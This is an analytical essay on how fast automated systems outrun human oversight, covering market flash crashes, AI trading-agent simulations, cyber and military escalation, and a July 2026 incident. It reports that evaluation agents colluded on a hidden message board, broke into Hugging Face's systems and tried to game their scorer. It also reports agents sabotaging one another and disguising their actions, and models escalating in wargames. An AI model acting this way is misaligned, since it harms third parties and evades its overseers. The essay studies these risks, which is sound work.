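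High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Their computers trade all day and try to hold very little at any time. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000, which had done about a third of all trading over the previous three days. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the order. Other buyers offset their purchases by selling the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market.

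Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe what happened next in an earlier version of the study, first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014. After buying about 3,000 contracts in ten minutes, some high-frequency traders began to sell aggressively, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. The fund company's program based its sales on market volume, and all these trades counted towards that volume. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program would respond to 27,000 traded contracts by selling roughly 2,400 more in the next minute, even if hardly any of the 27,000 had gone to buyers who would keep them. Each side followed a rule that made sense by itself, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did.

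By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. Many traders had left instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. The exchange's software halts trading when such instructions are about to trigger one another and push the price beyond a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points. It halted trading for five seconds, during which traders could place, change or cancel orders but the exchange carried none of them out. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does every morning.

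Over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose by 6.4 per cent, back to about where it had started, even though the fund company's program was still selling. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, almost three times as fast as before the halt. But the number of buyers had increased, as figures from the 2014 version show for accounts that ended the day with a clearly larger or smaller position than they had at the start.

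| Contracts | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales by sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Net purchases by buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Sales without a lasting buyer | 33,934 | none |

The most extreme prices occurred in individual shares, some of them after the futures had begun to recover. Dealers' automated systems paused, as designed, when prices moved beyond certain limits. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), this left traders to assess the risks of restarting. Meanwhile, automatic sell orders from private investors kept arriving when there were almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

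Halting trading therefore helped in one market and did harm in the other. CME stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and let them return together, whereas the dealers stopped one by one, each withdrawing its buy orders as it left. Every dealer was following a sensible safety procedure that put people back in charge, but those people needed several minutes to check whether their data were right.

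### The argument over high-frequency traders

CME Group, which owns the exchange, argued that the E-mini market had gone on absorbing orders "in an orderly fashion" while the stock market was in crisis. As evidence, it compared how far prices moved each minute in the futures and in a large fund that tracks the same index. Between about 2:45 and 2:50, the futures' moves were as small as a fifth of the fund's. But most of those five minutes came after the halt, and the market does not seem to have been orderly just before it, judging by the regulators' count of buy orders.

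In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that high-frequency trading made the crash worse but did not start it. In their example, traders are still offering to buy 100 contracts at 1,000.00. A high-frequency trader sees that these offers are about to run out, sells 100 contracts to those buyers, and immediately offers to buy at 999.75. If the price keeps falling, the trader buys the contracts back for $12.50 less each, a profit of $1,250. On an ordinary day, this moves the price a few milliseconds earlier than it otherwise would. In a falling market, it uses up the last buy orders faster and makes it more expensive for slower dealers to stay in the market.

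The trading records fit this description. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the purchases in which the buyer accepted an existing offer. Just before the price rose, their share was 58 per cent.

The published version covers a narrower question, whether high-frequency traders behaved differently on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found essentially the same relationship during the fall as on the calm days. Among slower dealers, the relationship did change. This shows that the high-frequency traders did not panic, but they could still have made the crash worse, because a trading rule that is harmless in a calm market can do damage in a falling one. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped sharply.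 The evidence suggests that they amplified a fall that others had started.

It is less clear who started the crash. The data company Nanex maintained that the fund company only waited for buyers to come to it and never accepted existing buy offers, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were to sell at whatever price was available. In 2015, almost five years after the 36-minute crash and recovery, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

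Outside researchers will find it hard to settle the matter because the trading records are confidential, and the CFTC ended academic access to them after the first results came out. Kirilenko and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever check their findings independently.

### Price jumps that nobody could have stopped

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for "ultrafast extreme events", in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction without moving back, and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day on average. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to see that the king is in check. Extreme events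 became much more frequent at durations below about a second, so the team inferred that markets enter a different regime at that speed, one in which only machines take part.

The definition covers only the speed and size of a price movement, not its cause. Suppose a share costs $20 and has a few buy orders at every cent below that. A single sell order large enough to fill all the buy orders down to $19.80 would produce 20 downward moves and a fall of 1 per cent within milliseconds. A person could have sent that order, without any programs reacting to each other. Golub, Keane and Poon studied similar events in 2012 and attributed most of them to a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. They blamed the rules for trading across many exchanges more than the machines. Gao and Mizrach found breakdowns in American share trading in every year from 1993 to 2011, a period that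 begins well before high-frequency trading became common.

Johnson and colleagues' count is therefore good evidence that prices often move too fast for people to intervene, but weak evidence that interactions between machines cause these moves. It also shows that a very large speed gap can be harmless, since no overseer could have stopped any of the 18,520 events and hardly anyone outside the markets noticed them.

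### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2010, the fund company got the trades it had ordered, though at poor prices. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, lost control of its own trading system and lost more than $460 million. The SEC described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried the marker that switched it on. The function split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out, but it no longer registered when the customer's order was filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks.

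Before trading began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function, but Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, the staff saw that something was wrong. They mistakenly suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then switched on the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it kept trading.

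The fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average. Of the four parts of the oversight delay, understanding the problem took the most time, and the firm's wrong diagnosis did more harm than having none would have. Someone with the authority to disconnect all eight servers could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis.

Knight's competitors did not help. They had no duty to find out why a rival was buying high and selling low, and they profited as long as it continued. The exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved most. Rivalry among many firms kept the wider market stable, but it did not protect Knight after its staff lost control of its trading. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

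### Language models as traders

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, but language-model agents can read the news and choose a strategy. Ordinary investors have begun to use these agents, and by September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents could trade. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that professional firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

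Breeden worries most that trading agents may respond alike to the same trigger and so amplify a market's swings, especially if their goals have drifted from those their owners set. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations of such herding. In Project Logos, they observe language-model agents in an artificial market to identify which design features make the agents herd. Breeden announced no results from the project. She said that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and raised the possibility of kill switches for a whole market.

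*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports detailed results from a similar experiment. Wang and Saxena first asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. They then filled a simulated market with agents that buy and sell with the same probabilities as the models. Each agent decides once every four minutes, because Wang and Saxena timed a published trading system and found that it takes about that long. The share is worth $100, and other traders who know this buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

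The other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is too low, and this rate determines how much selling the market can absorb. If somebody sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should settle about $2.50 too low, where the other traders buy as fast as the seller sells. In the simulation it fell by 2.6 per cent. If 400 agents sell the same total within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price should fall by about $6.25. It actually fell by 9.6 per cent, probably because each agent sold its entire holding in one order and because prices in the simulation react more strongly when the market is volatile.

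Flash crashes, which Wang and Saxena define as falls of at least 5 per cent, became more common as the number of agents grew. After a false news report, the market crashed in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

The type of agent mattered more when prices fell because somebody else was selling than when they fell because of a false report. The table shows the average fall with 400 agents. The large sale is 120,000 shares, and the 2010-sized crash comes from a sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes.

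| Trigger | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Large sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 2010-sized crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Luna never traded on price changes alone, so its agents could start a crash but not deepen one. DeepSeek often sold when the price had dropped sharply and its shares were already losing money. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the large sale became a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, and 800 of its agents were needed to reach a similar rate.

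When DeepSeek agents decided every two minutes instead of every four, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent, and when they decided every minute, it reached 35.9 per cent. The other traders bought no faster than before, so the agents' sales piled up. Even one decision a minute is slow enough for an attentive person to follow, but hundreds of agents overwhelmed this market by making the same decision within a few minutes.

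Differences between the agents could reduce crashes, but not once there were too many agents. When each acted on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents crashed the market after the false report in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 did so in 97 per cent. Wang and Saxena also told the models to act for five kinds of investor, from a retiree to a day trader. This reduced the crash rate with 200 DeepSeek agents to 4 per cent, but 400 still caused a crash every time. The investor roles made Luna's agents less safe, because some now followed price trends and sold into a falling market. As a result, 400 Luna agents turned the large sale into a crash in every run.

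A precaution that protects one owner can harm everyone when many owners take it, as happened with the dealers of 2010. Many investors use a stop-loss, an instruction to sell once they have lost a certain amount. In simulations where every agent had a stop-loss set at 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. Automatic halts that stopped the agents from trading, without making them sell, largely removed their effect.

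Some of these percentages are uncertain. Each model's behaviour in a given situation is based on nine answers, and when Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the crash rate for the large sale with 300 DeepSeek agents ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The market is also small, similar to that for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for the false report to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all of them would have to hold the same share and make decisions like the same model.

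A more important limitation is that the simulation guarantees a recovery, because its other traders always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and never leave. In the 2010 crash, most buy orders disappeared when sellers needed them. The simulation is therefore more useful for showing how similar agents cause a fall than for predicting how it would end.

### How far the comparison goes

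Rival AI systems outside finance would lack much of what made the 2010 recovery possible. Every E-mini trade went through a single exchange, so one rule could stop all traders at once. The most extreme prices occurred in the underlying shares, which traded on several exchanges and through many dealers. The operator of an online marketplace could halt its trading agents in the same way, but hostile states have no shared operator that could halt their systems.

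CME could also write the trigger for its halt into a rule years in advance, because a fall of six index points is the same for every trader. Conflicts between AI agents have no comparable measure. Governments often can't tell an attack from a routine fault, so they would find it hard to agree on when an automatic halt should begin, even if they had someone to carry it out.

The fall in prices also gave investors a reason to buy, which helped to reverse it. They had their own estimates of what American companies were worth, and little about those companies had changed since midday, so buying became profitable when shares became much cheaper. In a conflict, failing defences can have the opposite effect, because they make a rival a more tempting target.

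Exchanges can reverse many market losses by cancelling trades. They cancelled more than 20,000 after the 2010 flash crash, but let most of Knight Capital's erroneous trades stand in 2012. The theft of a secret or the destruction of a power transformer can't be reversed this way. Traders also wanted the market to reopen, because they earn nothing while it is closed, but a government that is winning a conflict may see no reason to restore the previous situation.

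The quick recovery is good evidence that competing automated systems can return to order without people directing them second by second. A person can read about 25 words in five seconds, so few buyers can have studied the situation during the five-second halt. It is less clear how much the halt contributed. Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that it helped, but the low prices might have brought the buyers back anyway, and with only one crash, there is nothing to compare it with.

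The episode is less reassuring about human control. The fund company's program completed its order during the turmoil, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their account. That delay was tolerable because prices had settled close to where most people wanted them. The agents in Anthropic's translation experiment also settled their conflict quickly, but doing so meant abandoning some of their users' instructions.

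## Automated escalation in cyber operations and military crises

Bargain hunters can slow a falling market, but conflicts between states often lack a similar restraint, because a side that suffers damage has a reason to hit back harder. If AI agents responded for both sides, a minor incident could in principle lead to serious damage before any official had read the first report. How likely this is depends on which decisions governments let their agents make.

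### The steps of an escalation

A side that comes under cyberattack has to detect the attack, attribute it to someone and choose a response. The other side goes through the same steps when that response affects it. The conflict escalates if each response is stronger than the one before.

| Step | What software can speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flagging unusual activity | Telling an attack from a fault |
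| Attribution | Searching logs, comparing malicious code | Finding out who gave the order, with enough certainty to act |
| Choice of response | Listing options | Deciding which risks to accept and who answers for them |
| Effect on the other side | Delivering a cyber response | Leaders' judgement of what the response means |

Suppose it takes six hours to detect a cyberattack, ten days to attribute it, two days to choose a response and two hours to deliver it, or 296 hours in all. Software that made detection and delivery instantaneous would save eight hours, less than 3 per cent of the total. The sequence becomes fast only if agents are also allowed to decide whom to blame and how to retaliate.

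Governments have usually taken months to publicly name the culprit behind a cyberattack. The WannaCry attack disabled British hospital computers in May 2017, and the United States formally blamed North Korea that December. The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread worldwide, and Britain and the United States blamed Russia the following February. Officials often know earlier but hold back for diplomatic reasons, so identifying the attacker often takes less time than these dates suggest.

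The first guess about who is behind a cyberattack can also be wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. Attackers sometimes plant false evidence. The software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was made to look like the work of a North Korean group, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

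False evidence is more dangerous in a world with many poles. With only two, neither has a third to frame. With three, any pole can attack a second and make the third look guilty, so there are six combinations of attacker, victim and scapegoat. With five poles there are 60. An agent that retaliates against the most likely culprit gives every third party a way to start a fight between two rivals. Even without deliberate framing, an agent that identifies the attacker correctly nine times in ten has a 52 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong target in seven retaliations, if its errors are independent.

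Choosing a response is slow for a different reason. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt may have few consequences. Defenders work on live systems, often cannot tell whether an action helped, and may cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, since a company's board "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". The case for human judgement is stronger when the action is retaliation against another state.

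### The Slammer worm

A cyberattack can spread faster than defenders can respond, even if the program behind it has no intelligence. The Slammer worm, which spread on 25 January 2003, was a program of a few hundred bytes that copied itself from one computer to another through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for a reply.

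*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs how the worm spread. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, the worm was sending so many copies that the networks began to slow its spread. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in total.

Infections by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, so the limit on the delay of a proportional correction (1/a, where a is the growth rate) was about 12 seconds. Nobody could have noticed and understood the worm in that time. Network operators stopped most of its traffic within hours by blocking the channel it used, but by then it had reached nearly every computer it could infect.

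The damage was nevertheless limited. The worm congested networks, which disabled cash machines and delayed flights, but it did not delete files. Restarting a computer removed the worm, and installing a patch prevented reinfection. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier, so the owners of the infected machines had months to install it before the attack left them only seconds to react.

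Slammer also shows why automatic retaliation against the apparent source of an attack is dangerous. Almost every computer that sent out the worm belonged to another victim, so a defence that struck back at the sender would have added to the damage without reaching the worm's author, whom investigators never publicly identified.

### What agents can now do unaided

Slammer could only repeat an attack that its author had written in advance, whereas current agents can work out new ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's body for testing advanced AI models, describes a recent example. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which models practise attacks, and it represents a company that does sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted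 none.

The institute tested three OpenAI models, which worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
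| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its ranges. Progress had been quick. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier, 32-step range, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

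Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, roughly what an attacker who already had a foothold would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. Most importantly, it had automatic security controls but no team watching it, so the test cannot show whether a team would have noticed the models. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

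These attacks took hours, so a security team that noticed one early would have had time to respond. The speed gap matters more when there are many attacks. At the median cost, an owner could run 100 attacks on networks like this one at once for about $17,000. A national response centre would then have to deal with 100 intrusions on the same day.

Criminals already use agents in this way, though with less ingenuity. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This puts pressure on defenders to automate their own responses, and the best-known argument about accidental war between machines starts from that pressure.

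### The argument for a flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, described the risk of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). In such a war, automated systems would start or widen a fight before people could stop them. The term comes from the stock market flash crash of 2010.

Scharre argues that competition pushes militaries to give their systems more freedom to act, because each fears that a rival with faster systems will win. This has already happened in missile defence, where ships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes because an attack may leave only seconds to respond. It is less clear that the pressure extends to decisions to start a campaign, since taking an hour to decide rarely causes a country to lose a war.

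The argument also requires that rivals cannot test their systems together. This premise is well supported, because militaries keep their systems' rules secret and a rival may change its rules overnight. In the equations for arms races, two sides can be unstable in combination even if each is stable alone, so one side could not find the problem by testing only its own system.

Scharre infers from this that some encounters will surprise both sides. Automated systems do make mistakes in war. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The incidents did not escalate because the victims were allies. For a misidentification to escalate, the other side's systems must respond and then draw a stronger reply. Nobody has published a case in which two militaries' autonomous systems escalated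 a conflict this way.

The remaining premises are that such an exchange would be too fast for people and that nobody could halt both sides. Some exchanges in cyberspace may well be too fast, as Slammer suggests. Physical forces are slower, because missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take days to get into position. In most conflicts between states, nobody could halt both sides.

The weakest step in Scharre's argument is the one from a brief exchange to a war. Automated systems can use only the weapons that people have already armed and placed within reach. Once these have fired or failed, leaders must decide whether to send more. They may decide to stop, but dead soldiers, an angry public or uncertainty about whether the attack was intentional could make that harder. The argument is therefore more convincing about machines starting a crisis than about machines fighting a whole war by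 accident. The limit on weapons is less reassuring in cyber operations, because an agent may be able to keep finding new targets without any supplies from its owner.

### Wargames with people and with language models

Researchers use wargames to study flash wars because they cannot observe a real one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which human players managed a crisis in a future where AI and autonomous systems were widespread. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

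The players created some of the danger themselves by switching their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a driver in the game of Chicken might throw away the steering wheel. A setting that impresses a rival also removes the chance to reconsider. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

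The game was exploratory. It shows how an escalation of this kind might happen, but one game cannot show how often speed leads to escalation or how the same players would have behaved with slower systems. Wong and colleagues called for further games at the operational and strategic levels.

Later researchers replaced the players with language models, which can repeat a crisis many times. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. At each step the models chose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Those models are now far out of date, so the study matters mainly for establishing the method.

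*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on questions built from 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended clearly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Each question was separate, so the test measured a model's initial tendency and could not show how two models would react to each other.

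In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used battlefield (tactical) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in to its opponent. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced a concession.

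One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This result is relevant to speed gaps because a rival's fast agents can create deadlines. But the deadline in the games was part of the story and did not limit how long the model could think.

The 95 per cent figure is not a forecast. The games offered a ladder of escalation that included nuclear weapons, no lives were at stake, and 21 games among three models is a small sample. Newer models have since replaced all three. No human teams played the same games, so we don't know whether people would have behaved differently. In an earlier comparison from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to language models. The responses were broadly similar, but the models' could be more aggressive.

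These simulations all advanced turn by turn, so none tests what happens when agents act within seconds and their overseers need hours. They do show that some models escalate when they have the authority to. A government that used such a model only for advice would take a much smaller risk than one that let it act.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's translation experiment is closer to the problem because its three agents acted in real time on real computers. They were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Each agent had its own computer, and the program ran on a fourth that all three shared. Anthropic tested several Claude models, ran 120 episodes for each model, and observed every episode for four hours.

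The three agents were following instructions that happened to be incompatible. Each soon noticed that something was undoing its work and assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. This mistake led them to sabotage one another while protecting their own work, and some disguised their actions as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, shutting the others out of the shared machine. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. In a third group, every agent accepted a truce, and in the rest, the agents had reached no settlement after four hours.

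Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly fought until one agent won or time ran out. According to Hyrax, a software blog, 61 per cent of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60 per cent of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, while dozens with the two oldest models were unresolved after four.

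Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and in some episodes they then restored access and negotiated a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. If an overseer takes an hour to respond, what the agents do in the first few minutes may matter more than the final settlement. The agents here could restore each other's access, but if an agent shut down a hospital's network, restoring it later would not make up for the hours of treatment that patients had missed.

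Still, the truces are evidence that fast agents can de-escalate. In many of them, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent, apologised, and removed their malicious code. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". A government would find it hard to admit this in public.

The result may not carry over to rival states. All three agents ran on the same model, which probably made it easier for them to understand each other. Anthropic also does not say whether it had trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. The conflict was a misunderstanding that the agents could clear up by comparing instructions. Agents of hostile governments might compare instructions and find that their owners want opposite things. Either owner might then forbid a truce or treat an agent that offered one as a traitor.

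### When speed makes a conflict safer

A fast defence can make an attack pointless. Suppose software checks a network every hour and has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an intruder each time. An attack lasting t hours then has a 0.9^t chance of finishing unseen. The table applies this formula to the durations on Zero Energy only as an illustration, since that network had no active defenders.

| Duration of the attack | Checked every hour | Checked every 15 minutes |
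|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5.3 hours (fastest run) | 57% | 11% |

If an attacker gains 10 by finishing unseen and loses 5 if the defender catches it, the attack is worth trying only when its chance of success is above one third. The fastest of the three attacks meets that threshold when the defender checks hourly, but none does when the defender checks every 15 minutes. The attacker loses 5 only if the defender can tell who it was, so slow attribution weakens deterrence even when detection is fast.

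Fast defence also reduces the pressure to strike first. A government that fears losing its networks in the first minutes of a conflict has a reason to attack before its rival does. If it can isolate the damage and restore its systems within an hour, it can wait ten days to establish reliably who attacked it. In this form of supervisory control, software contains the damage while people decide how to respond to the attacker.

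Isolating one's own computers also does nothing to the other side. The attacker has nothing new to retaliate for, so the loop stops, whereas a counterattack would continue it. Governments could therefore let agents defend their own networks at full speed and leave any action on a rival's network to people.

Governments often break into their rivals' networks and watch from inside to learn about attacks early. The rival cannot easily tell whether an intruder is there to watch or to prepare an attack. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) describes this problem, and agents that can break into a network in an afternoon are likely to make it worse.

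Even purely defensive automation carries risks. The NCSC suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and by how critical the system is. By these criteria, disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes is a good candidate for automation, while shutting down a power station's control system is a poor one. Chismon thinks agents are not yet reliable enough for organisations to depend on, and the NCSC is still looking for ways to make agents' defensive actions safe.

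AI has clearly helped find and fix software flaws. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the computers that install it, and Slammer infected machines whose owners had not installed the available fix.

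Fast communication can also help rivals de-escalate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A second, harsher message arrived before the Americans had answered the first. The two governments set up a direct communications link the following year. AI agents could exchange technical evidence within minutes, for example to show that what looked like an attack was a fault in a shared supplier's software.

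So far, human decision-makers have rarely let cyber operations escalate. Valeriano, Jensen and Maness catalogued operations conducted between rival states since 2000 for *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and found that most provoked a limited response or none. This suggests that cyber conflict has no strong tendency to escalate by itself. But people decided how to respond in those cases, often weeks later, and that delay, which automation would remove, may have helped prevent escalation.

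### The false alarm of 1983

The usual example of how human delay can help comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his commanders.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

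Petrov used the pause to consider whether the report made sense, drawing on information the satellite system lacked. A system that launched automatically on every alarm would not have included this check. The pause also allowed time for more evidence to arrive, since ground radars would have detected any real missiles some minutes later.

One case cannot show how reliable people are. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Another officer might have judged differently. The case is also famous because it ended well, so it is weak evidence of how often human judgement fails. Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September, Soviet commanders mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane, and a fighter pilot shot it down on orders from the ground, killing all 269 people on board. People were in charge at every step,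 and they had been tracking the aircraft for more than two hours.

Petrov's reasoning may not have required a person. Designers could have programmed the system to disregard any warning of fewer than, say, 50 missiles until radar confirmed it. But they would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Petrov came up with it during the alarm.

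## The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems. Unlike Petrov, who had only a few minutes to judge a warning but did receive it, OpenAI didn't find out until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI also gave access to Wijk and colleagues from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

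### The agents' clock

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

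At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, one of the agents set up a message board inside an internal service that supplied software to all of them, and asked for help. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

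The agents worked out the hidden texts within hours, but they believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained the texts, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The table combines times from OpenAI's technical report and the other accounts, in hours since the message board started.

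| Time (UTC) | Hours | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | 0 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 35 | An agent shares working login credentials for Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:38 | 54 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | 65 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, by 14:14 | 111 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
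| 19 July, 12:03 | 253 | A security alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | 259 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | over 265 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

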